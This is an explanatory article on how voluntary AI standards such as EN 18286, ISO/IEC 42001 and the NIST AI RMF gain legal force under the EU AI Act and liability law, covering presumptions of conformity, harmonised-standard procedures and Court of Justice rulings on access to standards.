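# How voluntary AI safety standards gain legal force through presumptions of conformity and liability

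## What voluntary AI standards are and how law can attach to them

A technical standard is a written specification of how to make, measure or manage something, so that different people can do it the same way. Standards set the size of A4 paper and the shape of screw threads, for example. Most are voluntary, meaning that publishing a standard does not by itself create a legal duty to follow it. In the past few years, standards bodies, governments and AI companies have begun to write standards for AI, covering matters such as how to test a system before release and who in a company should be responsible for its risks.

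Voluntary standards interest lawyers because laws about AI tend to use general terms. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its most detailed demands on "high-risk AI systems", which are systems with certain sensitive uses (hiring, law enforcement, critical infrastructure) or in products already covered by EU safety law. The provider of such a system must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". *Standard Setting*, a guide to the European process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), lists "acceptable to whom?" among the questions that a standard could settle. Courts that hear accident claims apply a test that is no more precise, "reasonable care". Engineers need specific instructions for meeting these requirements, and a standard is often the only detailed attempt in print.

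### Who writes the texts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, write standards for worldwide use. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that do the same for Europe. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the EU AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes measurements and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. AI developers also write rules for themselves.

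ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation oversees the AI it provides or uses. The standard is still in its first edition. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, gives organisations a method for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI. NIST wrote the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and is now revising it. A companion profile from July 2024 applies the method to generative AI.

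EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management system that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out how it will test its frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A developer can change its published framework at any time unless a law or contract prevents it.

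Of these four documents, only EN 18286 has the legal standing of a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which looks similar, would not be enough to satisfy European regulators. The Commission considers that the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system in the Act, so it asked for a new standard.

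Governments also still publish purely voluntary guidance, which an organisation can ignore without breaking any rule. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends ten practices to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity and notifying the government after an incident.

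### Standards for the organisation and standards for the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it prescribes how an organisation runs its processes but sets no results that the product must achieve. Its table of contents reflects this emphasis, with early clauses on the organisation's context and leadership. A company could in principle satisfy every clause and still sell a mediocre system, as long as it had assessed and recorded the system's shortcomings as the standard requires. EN 18286 is also a management-system standard.

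A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach in a specified test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, requires the face and fingerprint recognition that unlocks a device to wrongly accept a stranger less often than once in 10,000 attempts. This standard works because the task is narrow and everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Pouget and colleagues give food safety as the model case, where a laboratory can compare the lead in a sample with a limit in parts per million. They think the experts writing the high-risk AI standards are unlikely to be able to produce similar numbers, because the field is so varied and its products so new. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on a service that will grade models' performance in selected areas, but a grade becomes a performance standard only when somebody sets the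 score a model must reach.

The difference affects the evidence available to courts and regulators. An inspector can usually tell from a company's files whether it held the review that a management-system standard calls for, but not whether its product is safe. A failed performance test is much more direct evidence about the product, if a suitable test exists.

### Some legal vocabulary, and a house fire

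Suppose a developer sells an AI system that controls the pressure in a town's gas network. A published standard recommends that the developer feed the system false sensor readings before every update, to check whether it detects them and hands control to a human operator. The developer is behind schedule and skips the test. Some weeks after the update, a sensor fails and the system relies on its false readings. The pressure climbs and a house burns down.

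Much of what follows depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden normally falls on the accuser, so a regulator who thinks the gas system is unlawful must prove it, and a homeowner who blames the developer must prove that the developer is responsible.

A presumption can ease or move that burden. It is a rule by which proof of one fact counts as proof of another, and it is rebuttable if the other side may still bring evidence against it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for a number of years is dead. The family then does not have to prove the death, which may be impossible, and the presumption no longer holds if the person is found alive.

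The homeowner's most likely claim, in a country with English-style law, is negligence, the general claim for harm through carelessness. It has four elements, and the claimant has to establish every one of them, usually by showing that it is more likely than not:

- Duty: the developer owed people in the homeowner's position an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the developer fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable firm in its position.
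- Causation: the fire would not have happened without that failure, and is not too remote a result of it.
- Damage: the homeowner suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Continental European systems divide the matter differently, but a claim for fault there raises much the same questions.

A homeowner whose claim succeeds receives damages, which the developer pays and a court sets according to the loss. A regulator imposes a fine, which goes to the state, for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. The amount depends on the gravity of the breach and often on the size of the company. If a rule required the test, a developer that skipped it could be fined even in a year without any fires, while damages require a victim. The same conduct can also lead to both. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added new prohibitions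 and left individuals' remedies under national law in place.

### Four ways a voluntary text gains force

**A statute presumes compliance.** The EU uses this method. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those. The presumption applies once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity.

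The effect of skipping the false-reading test depends on whether the standard requires the test or only recommends it. Drafters at ISO and CEN write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. If the test is recommended, the gas developer can skip it and still conform to the standard. If it is required, a developer that skips it loses the presumption of conformity on that point but has not broken the law by doing so. Before selling the system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. The provider does this itself or, for some systems, brings in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. The developer may try to show in this assessment, with its own evidence, that the system copes with bad sensors. Pouget and colleagues point out that providers may ignore the standards altogether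 and work from the legal text. But a company that does so has to guess what the authorities will accept, and that uncertainty probably pushes companies towards the standard more than any formal duty does.

None of these provisions would yet apply to the gas system. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as this one, and lists EN 18286 as the only published standard of those the Commission requested. The robustness standard, which would naturally cover a sensor test, is still in development. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may write the requirements itself, as "common specifications".

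Frontier models are further from a presumption of conformity. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. In the meantime, their providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption.

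**A court can use the standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.** This requires no action by a legislature. The homeowner's lawyer introduces the standard as evidence and argues that a reasonable developer would have run the test because experts in the field recommended it. Common industry practice, known as custom, can also serve as evidence. The developer may answer that it ran a different, better test, or that the recommendation was meant for another kind of system. The court need not accept the standard as the measure of care.

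Even if the breach is clear, the homeowner must still show that it caused the fire. If the recommended test covers sensors that go dead, and the sensor in the fire was still working but its readings were drifting slowly upwards, then running the test might have changed nothing and the claim could fail. The homeowner would be in a stronger position if a safety statute had made the test compulsory. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, which many American states apply, breaking such a statute is itself a breach of the duty of care, so the homeowner need not argue about what a reasonable firm would have done. The homeowner would still have to prove duty, causation and damage separately.

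**A statute rewards following a standard.** A legislature can create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard or procedure. Ohio did this in 2018 for companies that suffer data breaches. Under a similar statute for AI, the gas developer would have had a defence if it had run the test. By skipping the test, it loses only that defence, and the homeowner still has to prove negligence in the ordinary way. A firm that doubts it will be sued has little reason to seek this protection.

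A statute that refers to a document somebody else controls can also run into trouble when that document is revised. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. A statute that protects firms for following "the latest version" would adopt those deletions without a vote by the legislature that passed it, while one that names version 1.0 would base its protection on a text that NIST is replacing.

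**A statute can require a firm to follow its own safety policy.** Suppose no standard covers false sensor readings, but the developer promises on its website to ship no update without a sensor test. Breaking that promise would ordinarily embarrass the developer and perhaps lead to a complaint under consumer law that it had misled its customers. A statute can also make it an offence to depart from the published policy. A regulator could then fine the developer for skipping the test, even if no sensor had failed, without having to prove that the test was sensible.

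Frontier safety frameworks suit a law of this kind because they already consist of promises. The European code of practice moves some way toward such a law by specifying part of what a framework must contain. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a provider's framework to describe who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Rules about content are needed because a company can otherwise protect itself by promising less. If the gas developer's policy had never mentioned sensors, skipping the test would have broken no promise.

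## How a European standard creates a presumption of conformity

Legislators once tried to settle technical details in European product safety directives, and governments could take years to agree on them. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, legislators write only the "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve to protect the public, and private standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. The AI Act uses the same method, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets out who may request a harmonised standard, who may object to it and when it takes legal effect.

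The Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the gas developer that skipped the false-reading test, the relevant provision is Article 15, which requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A developer cannot test for that directly, but a harmonised standard on robustness could, for practical purposes, replace the phrase with particular tests.

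### From the request to the vote

The Commission begins by sending the standards bodies a formal request. It sent one for AI in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and later replaced it to match the final law. The current version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and names the articles that the standards must support. A committee of member states gives its opinion before the request goes out. CEN and CENELEC may decline the request, which ends the process.

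Although the standards are voluntary, the request controls their content closely. Each standard must include, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each must also have an annex, which CEN labels ZA, that matches its clauses to the provisions of the Act and lists any relevant requirement the standard leaves out. The scope of the presumption depends on this annex.

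The request is looser on accuracy. The standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure an accuracy metric, but it has to set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A provider following such a standard might still choose the accuracy level its own system must reach.

The experts of JTC 21, the joint committee for AI, then write the text. Commission officials attend as observers (there were seven when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman) and advise on the meaning of the Act, but do not vote or draft. The committee also assesses its own drafts against criteria that the standards bodies share with the Commission. The *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request* from ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, sets out these criteria and requires committees to complete the checklist before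 the public enquiry and again before the final vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the same criteria to every AI draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

A mature draft goes out to the national standards bodies for public enquiry. For EN 18286, the quality management standard, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The national bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. The committee revises the draft in response to the feedback and submits it to a formal vote.

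Once that vote opens, nobody may change any of the text except the annex that links the standard to the law (CEN-CENELEC, 2021). If the Commission finds a weak clause at this stage, the committee cannot strengthen it without starting another round, but it can stop claiming that the clause covers a legal requirement. The standard then goes forward but covers less of the law.

The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN's members come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, and must give a finished European standard the status of a national standard without altering it.

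### The Commission's check

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission to publish the reference of an adopted standard in the Official Journal "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, so the Commission has to decide whether it does. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) breaks this decision into nine questions in three steps. Officials first check formalities, such as whether the standard falls within a request and whether the drafting was open to the groups it should have included. They then identify which legal requirements the standard claims to cover, and with which clauses, and stop if the standard does not make this clear. Finally, they judge whether the clauses are good enough.

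The required level of proof is "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". If a standard fails on any requirement it claims to cover, publication of its reference should normally be refused. Alternatively, the reference can be published with a notice naming the requirements that the standard fails to meet. Providers then get the presumption of conformity for the other requirements it covers.

The shared checklist gives a better idea of what "good enough" means. Its criteria include the following:

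- The wording must leave "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard may offer options, but only with an objective criterion for choosing between them.
- Tests must be reproducible, and must show compliance in a way that somebody else can verify.
- Requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the firm.

Suppose the robustness standard required the gas developer to "test the system's response to sensor faults where appropriate". That clause would fail, because the developer decides what is appropriate. A clause would have a much better chance if it required the developer to replace each pressure sensor's readings in turn with a frozen value and record whether the system alerted an operator within 30 seconds. Two engineers who ran that test on the same system should get the same answer.

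The 2016 paper also treats it as a defect if a standard claims to cover a legal requirement but gives only a method of assessment, without the result to be achieved. This could be a problem for the accuracy standard. If the standard explains how to measure accuracy but leaves the level to the provider, it can hardly support a presumption that the level is high enough. It could still support the much narrower presumption that the provider measured and declared accuracy properly.

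EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so it seems to break the rule about products and firms. But under the 2016 paper, drafters should avoid management-system requirements unless the request calls for them, as it did here.

The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess draft standards for most products, but for the AI standards it decided to rely on its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its research service. After they checked EN 18286, the Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records.

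### What citation changes, and how to undo it

Between the adoption of EN 18286 in July and its citation in the Official Journal, a provider could follow every clause without gaining a presumption of conformity. After the citation, following the same text had legal consequences. The legal scholar Tretow (2026) calls this effect *faktische Geltungskraft*, or de facto force, which privately written standards acquire only through publication in the Official Journal. The Commission accepts that cited standards form part of EU law.

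A standard can lose its citation if a member state or the European Parliament lodges a formal objection, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. An accident can start the same procedure. If a national authority acts against an AI system, and the Commission agrees that the system broke the rules because of a shortcoming in a harmonised standard, the Act requires the Commission to open a review of the standard. The review can stop other providers from relying on the same clause.

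When a standards body revises a cited standard, the new edition has to go through the check again, and officials ask whether the level of safety has fallen. A statute that protects firms for following "the latest version" of a document would cover the new edition automatically. Under the checklist, a standard that refers to another standard should normally refer to a dated edition, so that another committee cannot change the legal effect by changing its own document.

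### How far the presumption reaches

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard, or to parts of one, is presumed to meet the requirements of Section 2, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

If the future robustness standard requires a test with dead sensors, and its Annex ZA lists sensors that drift slowly upwards as not covered, a developer that passes the test has the presumption only for dead sensors. An inspector who doubts the result must show that the system fails. For drifting sensors, the developer must produce its own evidence, even if it followed the entire standard. If it followed only half of the standard, it has the presumption only for what that half covers.

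Even where the presumption applies, it affects how compliance is proved and does not change the developer's duty. An authority that tests the gas system and finds that it ignores dead sensors can still order the developer to correct it, and a certificate would be little defence.

### EN 18286 and the wrong section of the Act

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Many readers misunderstand the word "quality", which in the October 2025 draft "can be understood as compliance with" all the Act's requirements for providers. That draft begins with identifying the rules that apply and a strategy for complying with them. It then covers management responsibilities, staff competence, design, testing, data management, changes to the AI system, supply chains, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An informative annex, which adopters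 of the standard need not follow, describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the AI system may affect.

To conform to a standard of this kind, the gas developer would need a written procedure for testing updates, a named person with authority to block a release, and records showing that both worked. The standard would not specify which sensor faults to test, so a developer could fully conform to EN 18286 and still breach Article 15.

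Annex ZA of EN 18286 covers parts of Article 17 and Article 11. It includes Article 11, on technical documentation, because the Commission did not request a separate standard on documentation and asked the committee to deal with it mainly through quality management. It does not cover paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 17, which contain few instructions that a standard could turn into procedures. Paragraph 2 makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size, paragraph 3 lets firms build on quality systems they already run under other EU laws, and paragraph 4 makes allowance for banks and other financial institutions.

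The gap matters most to small firms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act in July, extended paragraph 2's explicit protection to companies somewhat above the usual threshold for a small or medium-sized enterprise. But a ten-person company that adopts a simplified version of EN 18286 gets no presumption that it simplified the right parts, so it has to defend that choice itself.

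The larger difficulty is that Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2, while Article 17 is in Section 3, which contains the obligations of providers and other companies. Read literally, the Act gives the first standard cited under it a presumption for its documentation clauses, because Article 11 is in Section 2, but none for quality management, the subject of its title.

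The wording supports that literal reading. Article 40(1) extends the presumption to obligations for general-purpose models, so its drafters could have done the same for other obligations. The paragraph also concerns AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 is a standard for organisations. The Commission's June 2025 request likewise ties the presumption to "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15", although it also asks for a standard on Article 17.

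Nearly everything the institutions have done, however, suggests that EN 18286 does give a presumption for Article 17. The Commission requested the standard, assessed whether an international one could give that presumption, and published the reference of EN 18286 in the Official Journal, which it does mainly to create presumptions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially" with Article 17. Before the citation, adamleonsmith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption, and that caution was perhaps justified.

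Regulation 2026/1744 suggests that standards can create a presumption of conformity with Section 3, but does not settle the question. It adds a paragraph to Article 40(2) that instructs the Commission to request further standards, so that companies subject to both the AI Act and other product laws can comply with them together. These standards are to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3". The legislators evidently thought that a presumption for Section 3 was possible, but this paragraph only instructs the Commission about future requests. Article 40(1), which creates the presumption, still mentions only Section 2 for high-risk systems, and the legislators did not change it when they amended Article 40(2).

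A court would probably accept the wider reading, since the narrow one would make much of the Commission's request pointless. Authorities are also unlikely to argue that a standard the Commission cited has no effect. Still, EN 18286 gives providers slightly less certainty about Article 17 than the announcements suggest, and the fine for breaching a provider's obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

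### Why the international standard did not qualify

European standards may build on international ones, but for the AI Act the Commission's request permits this only where the international text is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved JTC 21 some work, but the Commission compared it with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

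ISO management standards and the AI Act define risk differently. The ISO standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so a delayed product launch or a lawsuit counts as a risk. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where the relevant harm is to health, safety or fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants therefore poses a serious risk under the Act even if it never reduces its owner's profits. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, which narrows the difference. But they weigh those effects within a framework built around their own objectives, whereas the goal of EN 18286 is compliance with the Act.

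Another obstacle, as adamleonsmith points out, is practical. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its safeguards from a list of controls, but harmonised standards may not leave that kind of decision to the provider. This flexibility counts against the international standard in the European check, although it also makes the standard usable by any organisation anywhere.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 contains tables of correspondences with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so a company already certified to either one can reuse much of its paperwork.

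### Doing without the standard

A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, the solutions it adopted instead to meet the requirement. The gas developer would have to list the sensor faults it considered, explain why it left others out, and report its test results and why it considers them good enough. A provider that followed the standard can cover many of these points by citing clause numbers.

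For some systems the choice also decides who carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 distinguishes three groups:

| Type of high-risk system | Provider has not applied harmonised standards in full | Provider has applied them in full |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Notified body | Provider may assess itself or use a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or gas supply | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
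| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as toys or medical devices | The procedure in the product law, without any self-assessment option that depends on standards | Provider may assess itself if the product law offers that option and the standards cover all of Section 2 |

In the first group, common specifications can take the place of standards. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

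Assessment by a notified body costs money and takes time, and the body can ask for the training data or demand further tests. For a maker of face recognition systems, the right to avoid this assessment is a much more tangible benefit than a shift in the burden of proof.

No provider can yet use the standards to self-assess. That right depends on standards for the requirements of Section 2, and EN 18286 covers only parts of Articles 11 and 17. The risk management standard, the most central of those needed, was still a draft in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. The rules start to apply to biometric systems in December 2027 and to products in August 2028. Unless more standards are cited by then, every provider in those groups that depends on the standards to self-assess will need a notified body.

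The July amendment tightened the rule for products by requiring assessment under the product laws to cover the provider's quality management system, so EN 18286 is useful there even while the other standards are missing. But the European Union also eased the process for manufacturers by confirming that they need not use a notified body merely because a product contains a high-risk AI system. If toy law, for example, lets a toymaker assess its own product when it has applied the right standards, the toymaker keeps that option when the toy contains such a system, as long as it also applies AI standards covering all of Section 2.

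As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption, but Article 41 allows this only if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed its deadline, dealt inadequately with fundamental rights or delivered a standard that did not match the request. Second, there must be no cited standard covering the requirement and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The standards bodies missed the request's deadline of 31 August 2025, so the dispute would be about what counts as a reasonable period.

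The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance instead, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Its reluctance is understandable because it would have to find the technical expertise itself and would lose the industry agreement that standards are supposed to reflect. Common specifications are also less voluntary than they look, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When a suitable standard is cited, the Commission must repeal any overlapping specifications.

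### How voluntary is voluntary?

The gas developer will assess its own system whether or not it adopts harmonised standards, so the legal pressure to adopt them is fairly weak. A company with good engineers and lawyers might even prefer not to use them if its system is unusual and the standard fits it badly.

The pressure to follow the standard comes mostly from other people's use of it. Inspectors need something to compare an unfamiliar quality system with, and adamleonsmith expects notified bodies and market authorities to use EN 18286 as their benchmark. A provider that designed its own system may then have to explain, clause by clause, why it differs from the standard. The provider may well succeed, but a company that followed the standard would not have to make that argument. The provider also cannot look for a more favorable European standard in another country, because CEN's members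 all adopt the same text.

The presumption also affects suppliers, including some that are subject to few of the high-risk rules. The Act requires a provider and the companies that supply its AI models or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that works to EN 18286, which has its own clause on supply chains, will naturally ask its suppliers for the information the standard requires it to document. If a supplier refuses, the provider can look for another one.

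In July 2026 the EU moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and into the Machinery Regulation, a separate safety law for industrial equipment. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the ones cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation too.

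## Whether privately written standards are law

For decades lawyers could treat a harmonised standard as a private document that was useful for proving compliance to an inspector. As late as 2014, it still seemed self-evident that technical standards were not binding, according to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017). The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since taken a different view. Its judgments concerned gravel, toys and cigarettes, but they also determine who may read an AI standard and who has final authority to interpret it. An earlier case about copper pipe fittings had already shown that a private standards body can be subject to rules meant for states.

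### From private text to EU law

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for joining water pipes and sold them in Germany with a certificate from the DVGW, a private gas and water industry association that writes standards and certifies products against them. The DVGW then added a 3,000-hour durability test to its standard, W 534, and cancelled Fra.bo's certificate when the company sent no report showing that its fittings had passed. A question in the European Parliament (2007) had criticised W 534 for going beyond the corresponding European standard, which contained no such test.

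Fra.bo argued that the DVGW had breached the EU's rules on the free movement of goods. Those rules normally bind states, but in July 2012 the Court applied them to the DVGW, a private association. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) sets out the reasons. German law treated certified fittings as compliant. A manufacturer could try to prove compliance another way, but the cost and paperwork made that route nearly useless, and virtually all customers bought certified fittings. So in practice the DVGW controlled entry to the German market.

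The Court did not say that W 534 was itself law. For AI, the judgment matters mainly because national certification schemes could face similar challenges. If a country's law accepted a private "trustworthy AI" seal as proof of compliance, and hospitals there bought only systems with the seal, a foreign developer that was refused the seal could use free movement law against the association that runs the scheme.

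The legal status of a standard's text came up in a dispute about a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can expand when it reacts with air and moisture, and the repairs cost €1.55 million, according to William Fry's *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*. The contract required stone that met the Irish version of a harmonised European standard, EN 13242. The Irish Supreme Court thought the builder should win under Irish law, but first it asked the Court of Justice whether that court could interpret EN 13242.

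In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard EN 13242. A private body had written the standard, but it did so at the Commission's request and to implement a directive, and the standard gained legal effect only when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Court concluded that a standard of this kind forms part of EU law.

This did not decide the builder's claim. EU Law Radar notes that national law alone determines whether a standard supplies an implied term of a private contract. The Court added that the directive's presumption that conforming products were fit for use did not settle whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the Irish law of sale. By the same reasoning, a town that bought the gas control system could still sue the developer for delivering a poor product, even if the system had a presumption of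 conformity under the AI Act.

If German and Spanish inspectors disagree about what a clause of EN 18286 requires, the Court of Justice now has the final say, and the committee that wrote the clause cannot overrule it. The European Commission also has to supervise the drafting. In *James Elliott* the Court referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work, and the Commission accepts that responsibility. After the judgment it revised its template for requesting standards and wrote its guidance on checking finished ones. For AI, it requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. But it says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the proper procedure and the text matches the legislation.

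### The right to read a standard

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling their documents. In 2018 two non-profit organisations that campaign for open access to official documents, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards cited under EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused. According to *Is it really all about the money*, the Commission relied on an exception for commercial interests in Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, because CEN held the copyright. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal.

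On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. The exception for commercial interests does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Court found one. The four standards formed part of EU law, and the rule of law requires that people have free access to the law so they can learn what it demands and check whether others comply. Advocate General Laila Medina, who advised the Court, had argued that a cited standard works like a mandatory rule for anyone who contests the presumption, as IEU Monitoring reported. For example, if residents wanted an inspector to examine the gas system, the developer could reply that it had met every clause of the standard, and they could not dispute this without a copy.

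Medina had also proposed that harmonised standards should not be protected by copyright. The Court did not address this proposal, and the standards bodies welcomed that in a statement reproduced in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). The applicants' lawyers nevertheless predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), because few people would buy standards that the Commission had to release for free. CEN and CENELEC replied that copyright could still limit what readers do with a released text. If they are right, a start-up could obtain EN 18286 for free but would need a licence to reproduce its clauses in compliance software.

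A longer dispute about cigarettes extended the right of access to cover international standards. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking thought these methods gave readings that were too low because they did not take enough account of smokers covering part of the filter. In 2018 it asked the Dutch product safety authority to act, but the authority refused. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that ISO standards made compulsory by EU law bind the general public only if the Official Journal has published them, although they bind companies that have access to the text. A Rotterdam court then decided that the ISO method did not bind the foundation.

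The case returned to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 21 April 2026. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", the public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property, and the EU must bear the cost. But because the foundation had obtained the ISO texts, it could not demand a different measurement method merely because the Official Journal had not printed them.

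A critic of an AI standard would have one advantage over a critic of the ISO methods, because the directive made those methods compulsory, whereas the AI Act only attaches a rebuttable presumption of conformity to a harmonised standard. A group that thinks a cited robustness test measures the wrong thing can therefore give an inspector other evidence that the system fails to meet the Act's requirements.

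ISO and IEC are meanwhile contesting how far the 2024 judgment reaches. In December 2024 they asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision to release international standards to people who had requested them. Their arguments, as the CJEU's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) summarises them, are that:

- the judgment covered only European harmonised standards;
- the Commission took their property without fair compensation;
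- it failed to consult them and offered the texts to people all over the world, including those not subject to EU law;
- disclosure conflicts with World Trade Organization agreements.

The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The April judgment weakens the first argument, at least for ISO texts that EU law makes compulsory, but the Court's remark about costs may support the second. CEN and CENELEC (2026) also stress that the judgment leaves copyright protection intact.

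Legal status and public access for an AI standard depend on whether the Commission has cited it. EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October, so the Commission should release it on request. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, and companies that want that standard have to buy it. The case would be harder if a future AI standard relied on an ISO document for a definition or a test. Providers could not apply the clause without the ISO document, which is a strong argument for access, but ISO and IEC would presumably resist releasing it.

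### Drafts and minutes

The Commission reads the right of access narrowly. It considers that drafts, experts' contributions, agendas and minutes do not form part of EU law, since a standard has no legal effect before its citation. It concludes that the 2024 judgment cannot establish an overriding public interest in disclosing them, and that the Commission must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The access law also covers only documents that an EU institution holds, and the Commission says it does not directly receive the minutes of JTC 21.

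Part of this argument is sound, because a draft that nobody can rely on differs from a text that shifts the burden of proof. But the Court held only that being law was enough to justify disclosure, not that it was necessary. Teresa Anjinho, who is inquiring into the AI standards, wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

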